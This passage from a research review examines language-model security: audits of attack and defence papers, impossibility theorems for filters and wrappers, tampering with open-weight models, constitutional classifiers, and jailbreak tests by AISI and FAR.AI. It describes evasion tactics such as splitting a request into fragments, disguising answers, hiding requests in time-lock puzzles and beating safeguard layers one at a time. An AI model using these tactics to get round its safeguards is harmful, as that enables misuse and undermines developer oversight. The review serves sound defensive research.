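The audit says that eight papers had unchecked labels, but it also gives the share as 15.3%, which would be 11 papers. Eight fits the audit's other figures better. The papers' own discussions covered only 15.7% of the problems that the reviewers found.

The audit covers more than attack papers. Of its 72 papers, 38 study the security or safety of language models, and 34 use the models for tasks such as finding bugs in software. Some pitfalls, such as cutting long inputs short, matter most for the second group. Papers in the first group clearly had, on average, just under two of the nine pitfalls, or about 20%.

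The most common pitfall is omitting details of the model version, even though attack success can vary widely between versions. Evertz and colleagues ran the same 16 types of attack on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and got success rates of 4.6% and 16.1%. A paper that names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could therefore report either number, and readers couldn't tell whether a later improvement came from a better attack or a different version.

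Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware can affect results even more. For one copy of CodeLlama, an open model for writing code, the success rate was 18.2% at full precision and 69.5% after the most extreme compression. Two suppliers' copies with the same moderate compression had rates of 15.5% and 58.2%. Papers often present differences of this size as evidence for a new attack or defence.

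### What these errors do to the ratio

The attack-to-defence ratio counts papers whether or not their results hold up. The 2025 re-test broke 12 defences, but it added one paper to the attack count and removed none from the defence count. An attack paper also stays in the count if its success rate turns out to depend on a faulty judge.

A ratio that counted only papers whose main claims hold up under a strong test would be more informative. If a share $a$ of attack papers and a share $d$ of defence papers meet that standard, Zhang's main ratio of 1.24 becomes $1.24 \cdot a/d$.

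If 80% of the attack claims and 50% of the defence claims held up under stronger tests, there would be about two working attacks per working defence. If both shares were the same, the ratio would stay at 1.24. The numbers of working attacks and working defences would be equal only if attack claims held up about 80% as often as defence claims.

An error in an attack paper often leaves the basic finding intact, since an attack that works 30% of the time instead of the reported 90% still reveals a weakness. An error in a defence paper can undermine the whole result, because a defence that lets through 90% of attacks instead of the reported 1% has failed at its main purpose. Membership inference may be an exception, because a flawed comparison there can make an attack appear to work when it doesn't.

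The number of working attacks per working defence is therefore probably higher than the ratio of attack papers to defence papers, but nobody can say by how much. Researchers have chosen defences for re-tests because they were prominent or illustrated different ideas, so their failure rates can't be applied to all defence papers. There is even less evidence on how well attacks hold up, because researchers rarely re-test them as a group. Re-testing a random sample of papers from each side would give usable estimates of the share of attacks and the share of defences that work.

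## Why large models are hard to defend

Many defences have failed even though their developers ran adaptive tests, so a lack of such tests can't fully explain the failures. Rando and colleagues argue in a 2026 ICML position paper that security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers, where a decade of research had already failed to solve them.

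They identify seven difficulties in defending large models and check which apply to each of six research areas. All seven apply to poisoning and six to jailbreaks, but only three apply to membership inference, so the argument fits some threats much better than others.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Whether a jailbreak has succeeded depends on a judgement about harm, and most people can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Success is often easier to check in prompt injection, where the attacker wants a particular action, such as sending an email, and a program can check whether the agent did it. However, nobody can define the full range of possible prompt injection attacks.

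It is also unclear what it would mean to remove the Harry Potter books from a large model, because the model may know the plot from reviews and encyclopedia articles without ever having seen the books. With a small classifier and a tidy dataset, the developer can delete one record and retrain.

Part of the argument that the problems are harder to solve is that effective attacks are harder to find for text than for images. Pixel values vary continuously, so a tester can calculate which tiny change to a picture will raise the model's error the most. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the same calculation is a poor guide to which tokens to change. This hinders attackers, but it also deprives defenders of the strong automatic attacks they need for adversarial training. The difficulty may be shrinking, because AI agents have devised search algorithms that outperform the existing ones. The lack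 of proofs that defences work looks more lasting, because nobody has an exact definition of harmful text to base them on.

Evaluation can be circular. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the one that judges them, both will miss the same harmful answers, and the defence may get a nearly perfect score. Companies also update closed models without notice, so researchers can't be sure they are testing the same system twice. Models that anyone can download don't have this second problem, and Rando and colleagues don't list it for unlearning or for models designed to resist fine-tuning.

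All of this also affects people who write attack papers, but less, because they can pick an example that nearly everyone would call harmful, while a defender has to decide what to do about borderline cases.

### What a bounded problem allows

Randomised smoothing gives an idea of what language-model research is missing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, apply it to any image classifier $f$. They prove that no change to a picture $x$ smaller than $R$ can alter the label that $f$ is most likely to give to noisy copies of $x$, where

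$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The term $p_A$ is the probability that $f$ gives the most likely label to a noisy copy, and $p_B$ is the probability for the runner-up. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability back into the corresponding $z$. The radius $R$ is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

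Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28, so

$$R \approx 0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64.$$

An attacker could change one pixel value by up to 163 steps on the 255-step scale, or 100 values by about 16 steps each, and the label would stay the same.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that fits the known probabilities. When an attacker shifts the picture by a distance $d$, the noisy copies shift with it. With only two labels, the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its probability of the original label falls from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers it from 90% to about 75%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Every other classifier with the same $p_A$ does at least as well, so the proof applies to networks of any size, regardless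 of how $f$ works.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them from many noisy copies of the input and uses cautious bounds. This leaves a small chance of error, which the defender can choose in advance.

The guarantee is also expensive. Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

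| Certified radius | Pictures with a correct and certified label | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise permits a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Even the largest radius here is small compared with the usual attacks on image classifiers. Changing every colour value in a 224-by-224 picture by the usual 8 steps moves it a distance of about 12. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also points out that normally distributed noise gives a guarantee only within a ball around the picture. Later work has extended the method to other shapes.

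Even the well-defined problem is far from solved. But researchers can measure their progress exactly, and a certificate holds against any later attack within its radius.

### Why harmful text has no comparable bound

Large models are hard to defend partly because it is difficult to measure the distance between two texts. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. A limit on the number of altered words would therefore allow some changes in meaning and forbid some faithful paraphrases.

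Even with a better measure of distance, a limit on how much an attacker can change the input wouldn't fit the purpose of defending a chatbot. Image researchers need that limit because the correct label depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog, the classifier should change its answer. The developer of a chatbot wants it never to explain how to make a nerve agent, whatever the user types, so there is no original prompt for the attacker to stay close to.

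Open-ended output also makes large models hard to defend. Smoothing proves robustness by counting votes among a fixed set of labels, but a chatbot rarely writes the same long answer twice. A defender could have a second model label each answer "harmful" or "harmless" and count those votes, but the proof would then cover only the second model's labels, which may be wrong. Checking each answer separately can also miss harm, because a user can split a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts.

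Researchers could still study bounded problems, such as stopping every jailbreak that adds at most a fixed number of tokens before a request. Rando and colleagues say that the field has largely avoided such problems and focused on realistic attackers instead.

### What the theoretical limits prove

Several teams have tried to prove that some defences for language models must fail. Their theorems are correct for the systems they describe, so their relevance depends mainly on how closely those systems resemble real ones.

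Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

$P$ is the probability that the model assigns to any text, $P_-$ and $P_+$ are the bad and good parts, and $\alpha$ is the initial weight of the bad part. Training to refuse makes $\alpha$ small. A number $\beta$ measures how easy it is to tell the parts apart, by how strongly each sentence typical of the bad part counts as evidence for it. Behaviour gets a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the bad part has an average score of at most $\gamma$, a negative number, whatever the prompt. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt will bring the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and that its length in sentences need only be

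$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

The prompt works like evidence in Bayesian reasoning. Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds in that part's favour, until the bad part dominates what the model writes next. Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments with Llama models that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 18 to 30 and $\beta$ is 5 to 20. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a prompt length of one to seven sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer would add only about 0.3 to 1.4 sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$.

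Other common protections also force the attacker to use a longer prompt, but they don't make the attack impossible. If the developer puts a safety instruction before every conversation, the required prompt length grows in proportion to the length of that instruction. Sampling $n$ answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds $\log n$ inside the brackets. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become part of its input and push it back towards good behaviour, so the attacker has to write more.

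The theorem applies only if the mixture contains a part that stays bad under every prompt, which is a stronger condition than the model giving some harmful text a tiny probability. Researchers can't extract such a part from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a model fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in. They tested traits such as agreeableness, not dangerous knowledge. The theorem does not rule out several defences, including removing a behaviour completely, limiting the length of prompts, and controlling the model's internal state while it runs.

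Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train models to refuse, may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. This conjecture is based on an estimate of $\beta$, which measures how distinguishable bad behaviour is from the model's other behaviour. The estimate was about five times higher for a model trained this way than for one that had only been pre-trained.

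*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models, no external filter that runs significantly faster than the model can stop every harmful prompt. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a known amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle. A model with enough computing time can solve it and follow the request, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

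The theorem on output filters applies even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. It assumes that harm is hard to recognise from the answer, as it might be in a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. It doesn't apply if anyone can see that an answer is harmful.

Both results show only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the ones they construct are contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts. That is a good reason not to rely on filters alone, but it doesn't support their broader conclusion that no external filter can make a system safe, since a particular deployed model may not be able to solve hidden puzzles. Their theorems also don't rule out safeguards that read the model's internal activity, and the one on prompts doesn't rule out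 a filter with as much computing power as the model.

The third result concerns wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that a wrapper can't have all of these properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every prompt safe.

For example, suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, a prompt's danger equals its number, and prompts below 0.5 are safe. The wrapper must leave every safe prompt unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 isn't safe. The same argument works in any connected space of prompts, and Bhatt and colleagues have checked the proof by computer.

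In this simple case, however, the wrapper could turn every dangerous prompt into 0.5, which is exactly at the limit. To prove that some prompts stay clearly dangerous, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises faster near the boundary than the wrapper can reduce it. Their theorem doesn't cover filters that block some prompts, because blocking is an abrupt change. It also doesn't cover safety training or checks on the output. Most protections in use are of these kinds, so the practical lesson is mainly that gentle rewriting isn't enough on its own.

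### Pictures as a way in

Vision-language models combine the difficulties of defending image and text inputs. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, call the image input a weak link because it is continuous and high-dimensional. Attackers can use the efficient search methods that work on image classifiers, but defenders can't directly reuse the classifiers' robustness certificates because the model outputs free text.

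Adding vision to a language model can also weaken its earlier safety training. Developers usually connect an image encoder to the model and fine-tune the combination on images paired with instructions. The encoder often stays fixed and has no protection of its own, while the language model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests. According to Ye and colleagues, this effect is greater when developers fine-tune more of the parameters.

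According to the survey *Safety at Scale*, adversarial training is widely regarded as the most effective defence for vision transformers, but the large amount of computation it requires has limited research on it. One method, AGAT, reduces this computation by dropping some of the image patches at each layer during training.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reviews research on attacks that use diffusion models to generate their inputs, including ten papers on vision-language models. These attacks still work less well against closed frontier models. But an attacker may not need to alter pixels at all, as the tests with innocent-looking pop-ups showed.

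### Removing concepts from image generators

Concept erasure is difficult even though the developer can name what to remove, which seems to make the task narrower than preventing harm in general. Most methods mainly break the link between the concept's name and images of it, and *M-ErasureBench* cites evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples can bring an erased concept back.

The newest methods try to change how the model forms the picture. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that one strong attack never recovered Van Gogh's style after erasure, and that attacks recovered erased celebrities at most 8% of the time. Erasing the style took 14 minutes on one high-end processor, about half as long as with STEREO. These good results come from the method's own developers, and earlier defences also looked strong at this stage. For nudity, VisualErase had to restrict its changes to selected parts of the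 model to preserve the quality of other images. A broad category like nudity overlaps with more of the images users legitimately want than one painter's style does.

Tests of erasure also vary a lot in difficulty. *GrOCE* (2025) reports a good balance between erasing and preserving on three image generators, using 80 template prompts about four cartoon characters. This shows that the method transfers between generators, but gives little evidence of whether someone trying to recover the characters would succeed.

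### Open weights

A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters. This helps researchers a lot, but the developer can no longer filter requests, ban users or withdraw the model. Attackers can change the model as well as its input, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that people can remove the safeguards of such models quickly and cheaply. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that researchers have studied the available defences less than those for closed models.

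Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test so far, *TamperBench*. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 settings for each combination. A separate program gave the answers to harmful requests a harm score from 0 to 1, based on how willing, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model, including five with added defences, reached a harm score above 0.74. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter as versions with 8 billion.

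Even harmless fine-tuning weakened the safeguards, so a company may accidentally damage them by adapting a model to its own documents. Defences did better against limited attacks. When Hossain and colleagues restricted the attack to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data, a tuned version of a defence called Booster cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it made almost no difference against the full attack.

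Most of these defences are meant to make refusals permanent, but they leave the dangerous knowledge in place. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) showed that attackers can often reach that knowledge without fine-tuning. Two defences built to resist fine-tuning kept attack success below 10% in most tests, but simple attacks without training raised it to between 16% and 96%.

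Unlearning is meant to delete knowledge from a model, but it tends to hide it instead. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best methods. In tests reported in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), no method resisted both fine-tuning and direct editing of the model while sparing useful skills.

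Removing dangerous material from the training data works better than adding safeguards after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out documents related to biological threats. A list of keywords flagged 8.4% of the pre-training documents. One version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents, and another had a small classifier check some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation. The resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The team found no loss in unrelated abilities.

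The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. A second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with this. But no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents.

Later research has strengthened the case for filtering in some ways. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering's advantage over unlearning grows with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the strictest filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during pre-training. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens to restore that knowledge as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made models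 worse at predicting the text they were supposed to retain, but this effect was smaller in larger models.

These gains are large in relative terms but start from a very low cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) estimates that reversing the filter on a 6.9-billion-parameter language model would cost less than $100. A twentyfold increase would raise that to only $2,000, although the twentyfold figure and the $100 estimate come from different models and subjects. In the study's experiments on protein models, reversing the filter cost more for larger models, so the price for a frontier model could be much higher. An attacker would also need the data that was filtered out, and getting it may be the harder part for a real weapon.

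The tamper resistance measured in filtered models may depend partly on how their parameters happen to be arranged. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rewrote the parameters of filtered and unfiltered models without changing what the models do. In a short attack of 293 training steps, the advantage of filtering could then disappear or even reverse. The experiment was small and doesn't refute the results from longer attacks, but it makes missing knowledge hard to treat as a proven barrier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it remains unclear how to estimate an open model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

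### The costs of defending

A defence has to be judged partly by how much it reduces a model's usefulness, because a model that refused every request would be safe but useless. This loss is difficult to measure for a model with thousands of uses.

The most visible drawback of defences is that they refuse harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will block 95 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks will be harmless. Blocking fewer harmless requests usually means letting more harmful ones through.

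Papers often measure poorly whether a defence suppresses too many answers. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence that rewrites prompts, acknowledges that such suppression can amount to a denial of service and that its tests only partly capture it. The paper tested the defence only against fixed attacks, so it may also understate the harm that gets through.

Defences can also damage a model's abilities. TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that refusals survive them, lowered the worst harm score in *TamperBench* by 0.12. But it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18, even before any attack. Roughly 8 percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Some of the apparent safety may come from this lost ability, because a model that can't answer exam questions is also less able to give harmful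 advice that works.

Filtering training data avoids most of this general damage, but it unavoidably weakens models for legitimate work that depends on the removed data. Knowledge of viruses is useful for vaccines as well as weapons. In the protein experiments, removing viral proteins made the models worse on viral proteins but not on other proteins, as intended, so a vaccine researcher would have to use a different model.

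One defence can also weaken another. Kuo and colleagues applied TAR to a Llama model that already had ordinary safety training. Without any attack, the model then complied with 29% of harmful requests on HarmBench, up from 7%. On another set of requests, compliance fell from 13% to 5%, so the effect depends on the test. Likewise, Rando and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning can increase the leakage of private data. Developers who combine protections need to test them together, since the results for each one alone may not carry over.

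### The case for more optimism

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their own argument, including that the problems look harder because researchers have started working on realistic ones. Attackers outside the laboratory were never limited to tiny changes in pixels. Researchers chose that limit because it was easy to state and because a system that couldn't withstand tiny changes had no hope against stronger attacks. If this objection is right, the lack of neat results on language models is partly due to researchers taking on more ambitious problems.

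This objection seems right about how the field changed, and it weakens the comparison between the two periods, but it doesn't make the new problems any easier. Rando and colleagues accept that messy, realistic attacks are worth studying when they reveal an immediate danger. For scientific understanding, they recommend smaller, well-defined problems on which researchers can measure progress.

Another objection is that blocking one kind of output may be easier than getting every input right. A classifier should label a picture of guacamole "guacamole" and never give a picture of a cat that label, so it has to recognise what each picture shows. A chatbot that must never give instructions for explosives can follow the same rule in every context. It can also refuse uncertain cases, which an ordinary classifier can't do.

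This helps more when the developer can describe the forbidden output precisely. Ordinary code can search for a particular password, but not for dangerous advice. Some researchers hope to recognise such advice from patterns inside the model instead of from the words. Rando and colleagues are sceptical, because similar detectors for altered images looked promising until attackers adapted to them. None of the theorems rules this approach out, though, and a developer who can tolerate some unnecessary refusals has an easier task than one who needs the right answer every time.

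## How much robustness deployed safeguards achieve

Companies that run the most capable models combine refusal training, classifiers on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring, because each fails too often on its own. When someone finds a new jailbreak, a company can train a classifier to block it. Anthropic did this in less than three weeks in one case in June 2026.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI, recommends that developers also monitor a model's reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer. This text can show that a model is about to help with an attack even if the final answer is in code.

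Developers don't expect these safeguards to stop every attack. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspects no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It aims to make each jailbreak either narrow in what it unlocks or very hard to find, and to detect successful attacks quickly. For this purpose, it keeps Claude Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, although it says the policy hurts its relations with customers.

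### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a company has three layers of protection and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, an attack has a 0.1% chance ($0.1^3$) of getting past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. Real systems are probably somewhere in between. For example, if the second layer misses half of the attacks that beat the first, and the third misses half of the rest, 2.5% get through, which is 25 times the figure for independent layers.

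A company gains most from layering safeguards that fail for different reasons. Unusual wording that fools one text classifier is likely to fool another trained on the same examples, while a monitor that reads the model's internal activity uses different information.

A safeguard that an attacker has a 0.1% chance of bypassing on each attempt gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Banning accounts helps a lot. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker has only about a 2% chance of succeeding before the ban, and would need about 50 accounts on average to succeed once. How much that deters attackers depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

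These calculations overestimate the defender's protection in some ways. Attackers learn from their failures, so later attempts are more likely to work. If the system's responses reveal which layer blocked a request, an attacker can work on one layer at a time. Three layers would then take about 10 attempts each, or 30 in total instead of 1,000, as long as the three tricks still work when combined.

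The biggest problem is a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful requests in a subject area. Once someone finds one, the chance of success per request rises from 0.1% to well over half, both for the finder and for anyone they share it with. Monitoring and rapid repair matter because they limit how long the jailbreak stays useful.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how its classifiers work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original system, which generates training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. When a new threat appears, developers can change the list and generate new examples. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23% more computation.

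*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found in this design. Attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. These tricks also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. This loss gives some protection, but the gap between 32% and 49% suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

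The main fix was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. Anthropic then made it cheaper by having a small classifier screen everything and pass about 10% of the traffic to a larger one. Paid testers tried to break each version:

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 1 |
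| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | about 0.3 |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The exchange classifiers look about twice as hard to break, but the counts are small. If all three systems were equally secure, a gap at least this favourable to the two exchange systems would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards for the two-stage test. But the time needed to find a universal jailbreak also suggests that exchange classifiers are harder to break. Testers found four that got answers to all eight questions against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

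No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert attackers outside the programme found some with automated tools and a lot of effort. Whether a bounty programme finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on who takes part.

The final version adds linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that look for signs of harm in numbers the model has already calculated while writing, so they need almost no extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and text classifiers worked better together than either did alone, so their failures are at least partly independent. A probe now does the first screening, and a probe and a text classifier together make the final decision.

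In a trial that didn't block anything, this system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests in a million, compared with 3,800 for the original system. It also used about a fortieth of the computation of the single-exchange classifier. If that classifier added about 35% to the computation needed to run the model, half as much again as the original system's 23%, the new system adds roughly 1%. These gains weaken the argument that strong filters have to be slow and annoying, at least for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the only subjects these classifiers cover. Few ordinary users ask about anything close to these subjects.

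In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. But in February 2026, a month after the paper came out, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly tests companies' safeguards by attacking them. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. The jailbroken models answered about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

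Breaking the best systems had become much harder, however. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one with a publicly known method. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

This result compares two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so the UK government made it sound more general than it was by presenting it as a 40-fold improvement between model generations. In the same round of research, AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) contrasts five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

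The figures also measure the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak. Someone who gets a working jailbreak from another person can use it within minutes, until the company blocks it. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop one.

More capable models weren't reliably more robust. In data from a public attack contest, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it. This is encouraging because companies can choose to make that effort, but it also means that safeguards won't improve just because models become more capable.

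AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every harmful cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

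### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

In July 2026, FAR.AI published the broadest comparison of safeguards between companies. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These include ways to frame or encode a request, and fixed follow-up messages. The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, of which the team tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker.

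The tests used 360 harmful requests, 72 on each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per subject. If it worked on at least half, they tested it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they tested it on all 72 requests for that subject. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of those 72.

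| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations and 77% of those the expert chose were universal jailbreaks for at least one subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, reports that cybersecurity was the cheapest subject to jailbreak, at $24. Anyone refused by a well-protected model could switch to a less protected one.

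The prices are useful for comparing models, but they aren't what an attack would cost on the open market. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, because no attack worked. With no successes in 1,000 random trials, the true share of working combinations could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 300,000 universal jailbreaks out of 100 million combinations.

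The automated judge probably made all the models look safer than they are. Compared with human labels, it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. At those rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the judge missed a third of real successes, so even a perfect attack would be expected to score only 67%. The judge may make fewer mistakes on the strongest attacks, since ten biological jailbreaks reached the threshold on an older model, Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues don't think these errors affect the ranking, and the gap between 385 and zero is too large for the errors to explain.

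The choice of attacks is a more serious limitation. FAR.AI used only static attacks, leaving out methods that adjust to the target's responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking. It found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although AISI had needed only six hours to develop one. OpenAI's updates may have blocked AISI's method by then, but a skilled person who learns from each failure is also a much harder test than a fixed list of attacks. The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that a company can defend a model against widely available attacks, but not how long either model would withstand a determined expert.

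FAR.AI links the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its constitutional classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers with ChatGPT Agent that July. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, had until recently been fairly pessimistic about defences against this kind of misuse, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast.

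### DeepSeek and newer models

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with open weights. The model refused every direct harmful request, but with any of three simple jailbreaks it complied with 98% to 100% of the requests in every subject. The jailbreaks took an estimated 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. Someone had posted the quickest one on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked without changes.

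The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Some earlier jailbreaks had made models' answers much worse, but defenders can't rely on that happening. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could still add filters, which it can't do on downloaded copies.

There is less evidence about models released since July. The security company F5 (2026) ranks models by how well they resist common attacks. In August it placed Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, in agreement with FAR.AI. A later edition, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, has Grok 4.7 third with 93.3 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 92.3. This suggests that Grok's safeguards have improved a lot. But F5 sells security products, and resistance to common attacks doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak.

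The protection a model needs also grows with its abilities. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in its risk framework, and says the model needs stronger safeguards because it can find and exploit unknown software flaws. A jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find might be enough of an obstacle if the model gives mediocre advice, but a criminal group would consider that cheap for a model that can break into well-defended computers.

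### Limiting what an agent can do

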